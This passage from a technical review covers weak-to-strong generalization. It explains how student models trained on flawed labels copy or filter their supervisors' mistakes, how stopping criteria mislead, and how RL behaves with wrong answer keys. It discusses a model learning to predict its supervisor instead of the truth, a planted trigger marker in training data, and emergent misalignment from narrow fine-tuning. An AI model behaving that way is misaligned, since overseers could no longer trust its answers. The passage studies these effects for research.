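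Li and Cai's results apply only to squared error and a student that responds linearly to its labels, so they don't cover fine-tuning that changes a network's features. Their experiments are all synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when mistakes were equally likely in every direction, but only 0.34 when they were concentrated in some directions. These experiments don't establish how often accuracy misleads developers in practice.

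## Mistakes that are as easy to learn as the intent

Early stopping reduces mistakes that the student learns more slowly than the intent, and weight decay reduces mistakes that take larger weights to store. If the mistakes share a feature, the student can learn them as quickly as the intent and store them in weights that are no larger, even though the supervisor makes no more mistakes than before.

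### Ten mistakes with one feature in common

In the earlier ridge example, each of the 100 film reviews has a shared feature and a private one, both of value 1. The intended label is +1 for every review, but the supervisor labels ten of them −1. When those ten mistakes were random, a penalty of λ = 2 was enough to correct them. If the ten are instead positive reviews that the supervisor marked negative because they contain the word "unfortunately", all ten share an extra feature of value 1 that no other review has.

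As before, a review's private weight is the part of its label that the other weights leave unexplained, divided by 1 + λ = 3. The shared weight s is the sum of all 100 private weights, and the extra weight c is the sum of the ten private weights of the mislabeled reviews:

s = 90 × (1 − s)/3 + c

c = 10 × (−1 − s − c)/3

The solution is s = 0.920 and c = −1.477. For a new positive review that contains "unfortunately", the student predicts 0.920 − 1.477 = −0.557, which has the wrong sign. The error rate and the penalty are the same as before, but the student now learns the mistake and applies it to new reviews.

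Fitting the mistakes also adds less to the sum of squared weights than before. When the mistakes were random, their ten private weights added 3.5. Now the extra weight and the ten private weights together add 2.4, and they fit the wrong labels much more closely.

Testing the student on the supervisor's held-back labels would not reveal the problem. Suppose 10% of new reviews are positive but contain the word "unfortunately", and the supervisor mislabels all of them. The student matches every held-back label but is wrong on those 10% of reviews. The student that was trained on random mistakes labels every review correctly, yet it matches only 90% of its supervisor's held-back labels.

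A stronger penalty can still help if the extra feature is weak enough:

| Value of the extra feature | Prediction at λ = 2 for a new positive review with the word | λ needed for the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.014 | 1.9 |
| 1 | −0.557 | 11.9 |
| 2 | −0.864 | 89 |
| 3 | −0.937 | No value works |

At λ = 89, the prediction for a new review without the word has fallen to 0.44. Early stopping also fails when the feature has a value of 3. In the first step of gradient descent, the 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones together raise the shared weight by 80 units. The wrong labels also lower the extra weight by 3 × 10 = 30 units. The prediction multiplies that weight by 3, so for a review containing the word, the net change is 80 − 90 = −10 units. The student gets these reviews wrong from the first step and keeps getting them wrong.

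Whether the student learns the mistake or the intent depends on how quickly and easily it can represent each. Predictability alone doesn't decide this, since a student stopped early in training can filter out a weaker model's errors even though they are perfectly predictable. A harmless mistake can also become harmful without any change in the labels, as in the MNIST experiment, where a brighter pixel made the shortcut easier to learn.

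### Labels with equal accuracy and different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers trained on a mid-sized language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only the first 10 to 1,000 features, while the student could use them all. The student could therefore copy its supervisor exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor on new questions.

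They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's error rate. Students trained on these were substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, having removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

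In a separate test, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models on several sets of labels with the same error rate. The models learned mistakes on the longest questions much faster than they learned a weaker model's mistakes. They often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random.

### Mistakes that people make

Human annotators also make mistakes that share features. CoNLL is a standard collection of news stories in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organizations. They often labeled the city in a soccer club's name as a location instead of as part of an organization's name. Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, traced a model's errors on new text, such as one on "Manchester United", back to training examples of this kind. They also planted an artificial marker in some training sentences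 so that it predicted the label "person" for the next word. In new sentences, the trained model labeled every word directly after the marker as a person.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, measured how much harm human mistakes do compared with random ones. They used 1,827 tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had labeled each word's part of speech. They treated the experts' labels as correct and replaced up to 20% of them with wrong ones. In some versions of the data, the wrong labels were random or depended only on the correct label, while in others they were labels that crowd workers had given. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each version.

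Accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high even when many training labels had artificial mistakes, but it fell linearly as the share of human mistakes grew. When the model trained on the crowd's majority vote, which was wrong for 20.5% of the words, it agreed with the experts on 82.0% of words, only about 2.5 percentage points better than the crowd.

The same model agreed with the crowd's own labels on 89.3% of test words, so a developer who had only those labels would have overestimated its accuracy by seven points. In another version, 5% of the labels were wrong, mostly because individual workers disagreed with the experts. The developer would then have underestimated the accuracy, measuring 89.3% when the true figure was 92.8%. Wrong test labels make a model's measured accuracy too low unless the model reproduces the same mistakes, in which case they can make it too high.

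Human mistakes were also harder to find than random ones. Many methods look for wrong labels among the examples with the highest loss, because a model that has learned the task gives a wrong label a low probability. Chong and colleagues measured the distance between the losses on wrong and correct labels. It was 5.6 for random mistakes, but only 2.3 for mistakes in the crowd's majority vote. In a collection of film reviews, it was 5.0 for random mistakes and 2.7 for real ones. The model had apparently learned to predict many of the human mistakes.

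Wei and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with human labeling mistakes and with artificial ones. The gap in accuracy was widest for their hardest set of labels, which gives an image a wrong label if any of the three workers who labeled it did. With 40% of the labels wrong, a standard network reached 77.7% accuracy with the human mistakes and 86.7% with the artificial ones. Because both sets confuse the same classes equally often, the difference must come from which images within each class have the wrong labels. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and the network more readily became highly confident in wrong answers when it trained on their mistakes.

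The training method affects the size of this gap. It shrank to 2.6 points with Co-teaching+, in which two networks pick out low-loss examples for each other. Early-learning regularization, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, did slightly better on the human mistakes.

The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-100, perhaps partly because the mistakes in many classes depended only on the class. For about half of the hundred classes, the researchers found no clear evidence that they depended on anything else. Some of the "mistakes" were also reasonable answers. In several photographs of a man holding up a flatfish, the workers chose "man", but the official label is "flatfish".

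### Mislabeled images from the web

In a third comparison, however, realistic mistakes did less harm than random ones. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied the mistakes that arise when a developer searches the web for a class name and labels every image found with that name. They collected more than 200,000 images this way and had three to five people check each label. They replaced a chosen share of the images in two standard datasets with mislabeled web images. For comparison, they gave the same share of the original images random wrong labels.

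The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test images when 40% of the training labels were wrong. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point in training, so it shows what perfect early stopping could achieve.

| Dataset and starting point | Random mistakes, best | Random mistakes, end | Web mistakes, best | Web mistakes, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
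| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |

At the end of training, the networks were much more accurate with web mistakes than with random ones, but early stopping helped less. For the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet, early stopping raised accuracy by 20.6 points with random mistakes and 6.7 with web mistakes. On the car images with web mistakes, it raised accuracy by less than one point. Jiang and colleagues conclude that when mistakes come from the web, networks may not learn the general pattern before they learn the mistakes.

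A method that the researchers designed for noisy labels was also less effective against web mistakes. It raised the best accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 16.3 points when half of the labels were randomly wrong and the network trained from scratch, but by 2.4 points with web mistakes. Tuning the strength of weight decay changed the pretrained networks' average best accuracy by about two points or less with either kind of mistake.

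Jiang and colleagues suggest that mislabeled images from the web do less harm because they resemble the correct ones. A search for "ladybug", for example, returns flies and other bugs. Another reason is probably that many of these images belong to none of the classes in the task. Learning to call a fly a ladybug doesn't lower a network's score on a test without flies. The workers in the CIFAR-10 study mislabeled the same kinds of images that were in the test, so learning their mistakes directly lowered the score. The harm from a systematic mistake therefore depends on how often similar inputs appear later, as well as on how easily the student learns the mistake.

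Recent work on labels written by language models has reached similar conclusions. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a benchmark for finding names in text, where real mistakes by experts, crowd workers, automatic rules and language models were considerably harder to deal with than simulated ones. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested remedies on four datasets, each with labels from three language models. Different labelers made different kinds of mistakes, and the best remedy was the one that matched the labeler. It improved scores by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but choosing it required a small set of correct labels.

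### Predicting what the supervisor would say

Paul Christiano and colleagues have argued that a very capable student might learn its supervisor's mistakes in a more general way. It could learn to predict what the supervisor would say and give that as its answer. The argument, which Burns and colleagues take up in their discussion of future models, has four steps:

1. A capable student can represent both the intended answer, f*, and the answer the supervisor would give, f* + e.
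2. The two answers agree wherever the supervisor is right. Where the supervisor is wrong, only the second matches the training label, so predicting the supervisor gives a lower loss.
3. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the student toward predicting the supervisor unless something else makes that harder to learn.
4. A model pretrained on large amounts of human writing is already good at predicting what people think and say, so predicting a human supervisor would not be much harder to learn.

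If all four steps hold, the student will repeat the supervisor's mistakes even on questions it could answer correctly. That would matter most on questions too hard for the supervisor to check. In the film review example, pretraining would have given the student one extra feature that identifies all of the supervisor's mistakes, whatever their causes.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth step. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though the larger students had more capacity to copy them and training did not stop early. But those supervisors were small language models, and pretraining had not specifically taught the students to imitate such models. Human supervisors could be much easier to imitate.

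To test what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added a sentence to every question, giving the supervisor's answer and asking for the student's opinion. The student could then match its labels by repeating that answer. On average, it recovered 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. This confirms that a student will imitate its supervisor if imitation is easy enough, but it doesn't show how easily a pretrained model could predict a human supervisor without such a hint.

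The results of Chong and colleagues are also consistent with the argument, since their model had learned from human writing and picked up the crowd's mistakes. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned which words the crowd tends to mislabel, without representing the workers' judgment at all.

### The prior in favor of the intent

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, explains why students often outperform the weaker models that supervise them by comparing training to Bayesian inference. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but pretraining leads the student to give the truth a higher prior probability. A penalty on the weights can act as a similar prior because it is larger for some functions than for others.

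A prior of this kind has a limit, because the evidence grows with every label and the prior does not. Suppose a student compares two explanations for yes-or-no labels, 10% of which are wrong. One is that the labels follow the intent with random mistakes in 10% of cases. The other predicts the supervisor's label every time. For 100 labels with ten mistakes, the first explanation gives a probability of

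0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

The second explanation gives a probability of 1. If the intent starts out a million times as probable as the second explanation, it becomes the less probable of the two after about 43 labels.

The prior can be much stronger than a million to one if the supervisor's habits are complicated. Under a common rule, each extra bit needed to describe a function halves its prior probability. In this example, each label provides about 0.47 bits of evidence for imitation. If describing the supervisor's habits takes 10,000 bits more than describing the intent, the intent remains more probable for about 21,000 labels. A student that already has a good model of the supervisor needs far fewer extra bits. Gradient descent doesn't compare explanations this way, so the numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that a preference for the intent is most reliable when the supervisor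 is hard to model and there are few labels.

EleutherAI's experiments give the idea mixed support. An 8-billion-parameter student outperformed a half-billion-parameter supervisor on all 21 text datasets where there was room to improve. The group then tried to make the student rely more on its prior. In one experiment, the student relabeled its training data and a fresh copy trained on the new labels, but two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement. Simple, strongly regularized classifiers built on the student's internal activity also generally did worse than ordinary training.

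One possible reason is that ordinary training already brings out most of what the student knows. EleutherAI also points out that repeated relabeling might lead the student to whatever function is most prominent in it, even if that function is unrelated to the task. The prior might therefore favor the wrong function, and a developer would need labels more reliable than the supervisor's to find out.

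### When copying a mistake costs accuracy elsewhere

Theoretical work on weak-to-strong generalization offers another reply, to the second step of the argument. Predicting the supervisor's labels gives a lower loss than answering correctly only if the student can tell which inputs the supervisor gets wrong. If it can't, a student that copies the mistakes will also give wrong answers on similar inputs that the supervisor labeled correctly.

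As in the earlier examples with clusters of similar inputs, the student then learns the majority label. If 100 positive reviews look alike to the student and the supervisor labels 20 of them negative, calling them all positive gives the lower loss, even if the 20 mistakes follow a consistent rule. This effect doesn't require a prior, and adding more reviews of the same kind doesn't weaken it.

This protection lasts only as long as the student can't distinguish the mislabeled reviews from the others. If all 20 mislabeled reviews are sarcastic, for instance, and the student learns to detect sarcasm, it can copy those mistakes and still label the other 80 correctly. The linear classifiers of Burns and colleagues were an extreme case, because the student had all of its supervisor's features and could copy the supervisor's mistakes without difficulty.

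Burns and colleagues observed that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though more capable models can usually make finer distinctions and so might be expected to copy more. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting one another's errors when there is relatively little fine-tuning data. A student that can represent a distinction may still not learn it from a few thousand labels. With many more labels, or with a supervisor that the student already knows how to predict, larger students might copy more mistakes than smaller ones.

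## Language models trained on weak labels, and when to stop

If models become more accurate than the people who label their training data, the labels will contain mistakes that the models could have avoided. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a measurable version of this problem, in which a small language model supplies the labels instead of a human.

A small pretrained model, fine-tuned on correct labels for part of a dataset, served as the supervisor. It labeled other examples, and a larger pretrained model, the student, was trained on those labels. A copy of the larger model was also fine-tuned on correct labels to measure how much improvement was possible. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor and this copy that the student closes.

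All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They were trained on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 standard datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is right. In the chess task, the model predicted the best move in a puzzle. In reward modeling, it predicted which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, based on data collected for ChatGPT. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to how they align models in practice.

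| Task | Training on weak labels | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Up to 2 epochs, stopped by held-back weak labels | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | 5 epochs | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | 1 epoch | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

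Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but they gained least on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues do not establish why. One clue is that the PGR rose by 10 to 20 points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This extra training may have made the features that matter for the task easier for the student to use.

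Training a series of models of intermediate size, each learning from the one before, helped in chess. The same method gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

### Accuracy that falls within one epoch

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors and applying them to new inputs. It wasn't memorizing repeated examples, because it had not yet seen any example twice. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

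To measure how much training too long hurt performance, Burns and colleagues found the step at which each student scored best on the true labels, which a developer in the situation they were simulating wouldn't have. On reward modeling, stopping at that step raised the PGR by about 5 points. On the language tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points over the end of training and by 10 points over stopping according to held-out weak labels. Stopping according to weak labels therefore captured only about a third of the possible gain. These figures are slightly too high because the best score in a run is partly luck.

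A point of PGR usually corresponds to less than a point of accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels would score 90%, 10 points of PGR correspond to 3 points of accuracy.

Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a simple, low-rank change in each layer. None of these gave a significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students match them less closely early in training but didn't improve their final performance on the task. These tests were preliminary and not carefully tuned. Still, one would expect the weight decay result if a small model's errors follow patterns, because the student then doesn't need separate weights to learn each error. The researchers note that regularization might matter more for students that are better at fitting their supervisor's labels.

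### How often student and supervisor agree

Copying also shows up in how often the two models give the same answer. On yes-or-no questions, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. Suppose the supervisor is right on a share s of questions, and the student is right on a share c of those and copies a share m of the supervisor's mistakes. Then

agreement = s × c + (1 − s) × m

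student's accuracy = s × c + (1 − s) × (1 − m)

A perfect student has c = 1 and m = 0, so it agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. With ordinary training, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, so they had copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, and agreement fell with size on all three kinds of task.

### A loss that reinforces the student's own answers

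Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language tasks by changing the loss. Their confidence loss is

(1 − α) × cross-entropy with the supervisor's label + α × cross-entropy with the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

This is the same as training on a mixture of the two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

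The weight α rose from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The students therefore learned what the task was before the loss began to reinforce their answers. The cutoff for rounding to "yes" split each batch in half, because the two answers were equally common in the data.

For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also made the stopping time matter less. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping by true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's agreement with its supervisor was lower than its accuracy, which by the formulas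 above means it copied fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

The method depends on the student's early answers being closer to the intended answers than the labels are. If the student copies the supervisor from the start, the loss reinforces the copied answers. In the earlier test where every question contained the supervisor's answer, the average PGR with the confidence loss was only about 5%.

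Even ordinary training on weak labels taught the students more than their answers showed. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the model's last-layer activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% on a model that had first trained on weak labels. The 78% was noticeably higher than the students' own accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Retraining the last layer had a similar effect in the earlier experiments with SGD and Adam.

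### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup differs from human supervision in two ways. One is that a future model may imitate people much more easily than these students imitated small language models. This concern is behind the argument about predicting what the supervisor would say.

The other is that people wrote the pretraining text, which probably contains answers to many of the test questions in some form. The weak labels may only have had to draw out what the students had already learned in pretraining. A model that knows more than people do must have learned some of what it knows in another way, and that knowledge may be harder to draw out.

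They checked the second concern with image models pretrained without class labels. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. Two students, both linear classifiers on the pretrained models' features, reached 60.7% and 64.2%, with PGRs of 58% and 42% respectively. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining data did not include the answers, at least on a task that people can do.

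### Why held-back weak labels stop training too late

Whether flawed labels can choose a good stopping time depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose each held-back label is wrong with probability p, at random, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 other classes. A student with true accuracy a matches a correct label whenever it is right. It matches a wrong label only if it happens to make the same error. Its measured accuracy is therefore

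(1 − p) × a + p × (1 − a)/(K − 1)

If the true accuracy a rises by one point, the measured accuracy rises by 1 − pK/(K − 1) points. This is positive as long as p, the fraction of wrong labels, is below (K − 1)/K, the same limit as before, which is 90% for ten classes. Below that limit, the student with the highest measured accuracy also has the highest true accuracy, given enough held-back examples.

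The noise only makes differences harder to detect. With two classes and 20% wrong labels, students with true accuracies of 80% and 90% score 68% and 74% against those labels. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it reliably takes nearly three times as many examples.

The formula fails if the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier film review example with the word "unfortunately", the student that copied the mistakes matched all of the supervisor's held-back labels, while the student that learned the intended task matched only 90%. A developer who trusts these labels will choose the student that copied the mistakes.

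In a real run, the student improves at the task while it learns the mistakes, so the two effects mix. Here is an invented example with yes-or-no questions and a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time:

| Checkpoint | Right where the supervisor is right | Mistakes copied | Score on held-back weak labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 30% | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 40% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
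| 3 | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 97.4% | 79.4% |

The student's score on the weak labels rises at every checkpoint, so the developer keeps the last one, which is less accurate than the supervisor. The second checkpoint is the most accurate. After that, the student loses more accuracy by copying the supervisor's mistakes than it gains on the other questions.

Held-out weak labels show when a student is memorizing individual examples. This may be why Burns and colleagues got part of the possible gain on the language tasks, but not all of it, when they used these labels to decide when to stop training.

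A developer could instead check the student against correct labels, and would need fairly few of them to choose a stopping time. Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions and differ by 3 points in accuracy. With about 440 correct labels, that difference is twice its standard error. Li and Cai similarly concluded that a small number of correct labels could determine which supervisor to choose, while unlabeled data could not.

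Correct labels are difficult to get for questions that are too hard for the supervisor, and labels for easy questions may not be a good substitute. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on puzzles with difficulty ratings above 2,000 they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. A developer who checked only easy puzzles would have seen an improvement that didn't extend to the hard ones.

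### Replications and later fixes

In the experiments described earlier, EleutherAI repeated the language tasks with models that anyone can download, using Qwen1.5 as the supervisor and Llama 3 as the student. It trained the students for up to three epochs with LoRA and the Adam optimizer, and used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop.

The students again outperformed their supervisors, but the benefit of the confidence loss was much less clear. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). This is consistent with the original result. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on Burns and colleagues' scale, and the confidence loss had also made little difference at that size in the original experiments.

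Two other changes to the loss did no better. One penalized uncertain predictions, and the other skipped examples on which the student was already confident. EleutherAI also tried to remove wrong labels before training. It fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activity and dropped the 10% of examples on which the classifiers disagreed most with the weak labels. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than those trained in the ordinary way.

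Removing wrong labels can also remove the questions the student most needs. In experiments on math problems, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong models overfitted a weaker model's wrong answers. It warns that filtering alone can leave a poorer set of questions and a student that does badly on hard ones. Its method improves both the labels and the questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% with some models. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct. Students trained on the trusted labels then supervise larger students, and the gains accumulate over successive students.

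These methods choose better labels without changing the optimizer. The optimizer could matter too, because it affects how much a student forgets from pretraining, and pretraining makes the intended task easy to learn. The advantage that Liu and colleagues found for fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer also held for Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained with AdamW. For the same improvement in math, the model lost less general ability after full fine-tuning with AdamW than after fine-tuning with Muon or LoRA.

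How LoRA compared with full fine-tuning depended on the learning rate. At the rate that was best for learning math, LoRA forgot less but also learned less. At lower rates, full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA. Liu and colleagues used ordinary training data, so it is still untested whether a model that forgets less also copies fewer mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning with wrong answers

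Many language models now learn reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the update depends on each solution's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the group of solutions, divided by the group's standard deviation. Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely.

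A wrong answer in the key therefore has an effect only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem whose key is wrong. If none matches the key, all rewards and advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If six are correct and two match the wrong key, the two that match have an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones have −0.58, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

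In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call these two cases inactive and active wrong labels, and argue that active ones do more harm. In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, every wrong label affects the weight updates, even if the student assigns it a very low probability.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 math problems, half of them labeled with wrong answers. Early in training, the model's most common answer became correct more often, at a similar rate on both halves. Later, accuracy on the mislabeled problems fell behind, as in other cases of early learning. Their explanation is that learning to solve correctly labeled problems also makes the right answer more likely on mislabeled ones, which is similar to the explanation for image classifiers.

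They turn this explanation into a theorem with a limit on the share of wrong labels. Roughly, if a correctly labeled problem helps a mislabeled one half as much as its own wrong label hurts it, the right answers keep gaining as long as fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. The theorem assumes that the model initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one in the answer key.

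Yang and colleagues then used the early phase of training to correct the labels. After a few epochs, their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and become more frequent. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks for inactive wrong labels. Before training, the model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary GRPO | With label correction |
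|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

Wrong labels hurt performance even when the model never reproduces them, because it learns nothing from those problems. Averaged over all noise levels, label correction improved performance by 3.6 points with inactive wrong labels and 3.9 points with active ones.

### How long to train with weak rewards

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that a model's tolerance for wrong answers depends heavily on its pretraining. They replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which makes the wrong labels active. Replacing up to 30% did little damage in most settings. Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, continued to improve on math and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama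 models got worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

The models that did badly also fitted their training problems fastest. The researchers measured fitting speed by training on only eight problems, all with correct answers, and recording when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum. They then compared the gains on the MATH-500 test problems before and after that point.

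| Model | Steps until the reward levels off | Gain before, in points | Largest further gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

The Llama model often reached the right answer through reasoning that didn't support it, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. Its training reward was nearly the same however many of the labels were wrong, so a fast rise in training reward isn't evidence that the model is learning what was intended.

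Rahman and colleagues recommend watching for the point where the reward levels off and test performance stops improving, because further training is unlikely to help. They found that preparing the model before training it on weak labels was more useful. When they pretrained a Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked-out reasoning, it improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Without the extra pretraining, a model fine-tuned on the same reasoning did not improve meaningfully at that noise level.

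Long training did the most damage when there was no answer key. One version rewarded the model for giving the same answer as most of its own attempts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that always matched the majority. Only the models specialized in mathematics benefited from this reward. Another version rewarded the model for being certain, and performance collapsed in every setting.

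The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues also reinforces a student's own answers, but it gives the supervisor's label a weight of at least 25%. That may be part of why it didn't lead to the same collapse.

### Conflicting results on wrong rewards

Some earlier studies reported that reinforcement learning works almost as well with entirely wrong answers as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data behind such claims and found that some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. With labels that were truly wrong, models did 8–10% worse on math benchmarks than with clean data, and versions of GRPO meant to improve on it did no better than the original. Real human errors in a set of database queries lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

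*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports more encouraging results, which fit a prediction that noisy rewards mainly slow learning as long as they still carry information about which solutions are correct. For example, if a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, a correct solution still gets 0.6 more reward on average than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a perfect checker.

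The two findings may be compatible. If a checker errs independently each time, its errors average out over many attempts, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer on every attempt, so the model can learn it. A checker that always accepts a certain kind of bad solution would have the same effect as a wrong key, and on many problems at once.

### When narrow training has broad effects

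The risk in all these experiments is that the student learns the supervisor's mistakes on similar inputs. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that this happens across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when training can make only the simplest possible change to a layer's weights.

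This is a question of implicit bias in the strict sense. If every training example is bad medical advice, "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" fit the examples equally well, so which one the model learns depends only on the training procedure and what the model already knows.

The linear example from the beginning shows how the broad version could win. Let one weight respond to any question, with a feature of value 2, and another only to medical questions, with a feature of value 1. If an output of 1 means bad advice, fitting the training data requires

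2 × general weight + medical weight = 1

Gradient descent from zero ends at a general weight of 0.4 and a medical weight of 0.2. The output on a cooking question is 0.8, so most of the fault carries over. The weights (0, 1) would confine the fault to medicine, but their squared size is 1 instead of 0.2. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data would rule out the broad solution.

It is unsettled whether language models generalize broadly for this reason. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well without the broad misbehavior. None of the strong runs found one. This is expected if training favors the broad solution, but they may not have tried the right schedule. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning also predicted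 how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so pretraining has some influence on which questions the misbehavior spreads to.

The effect may also be less stable than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, mostly because of a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.
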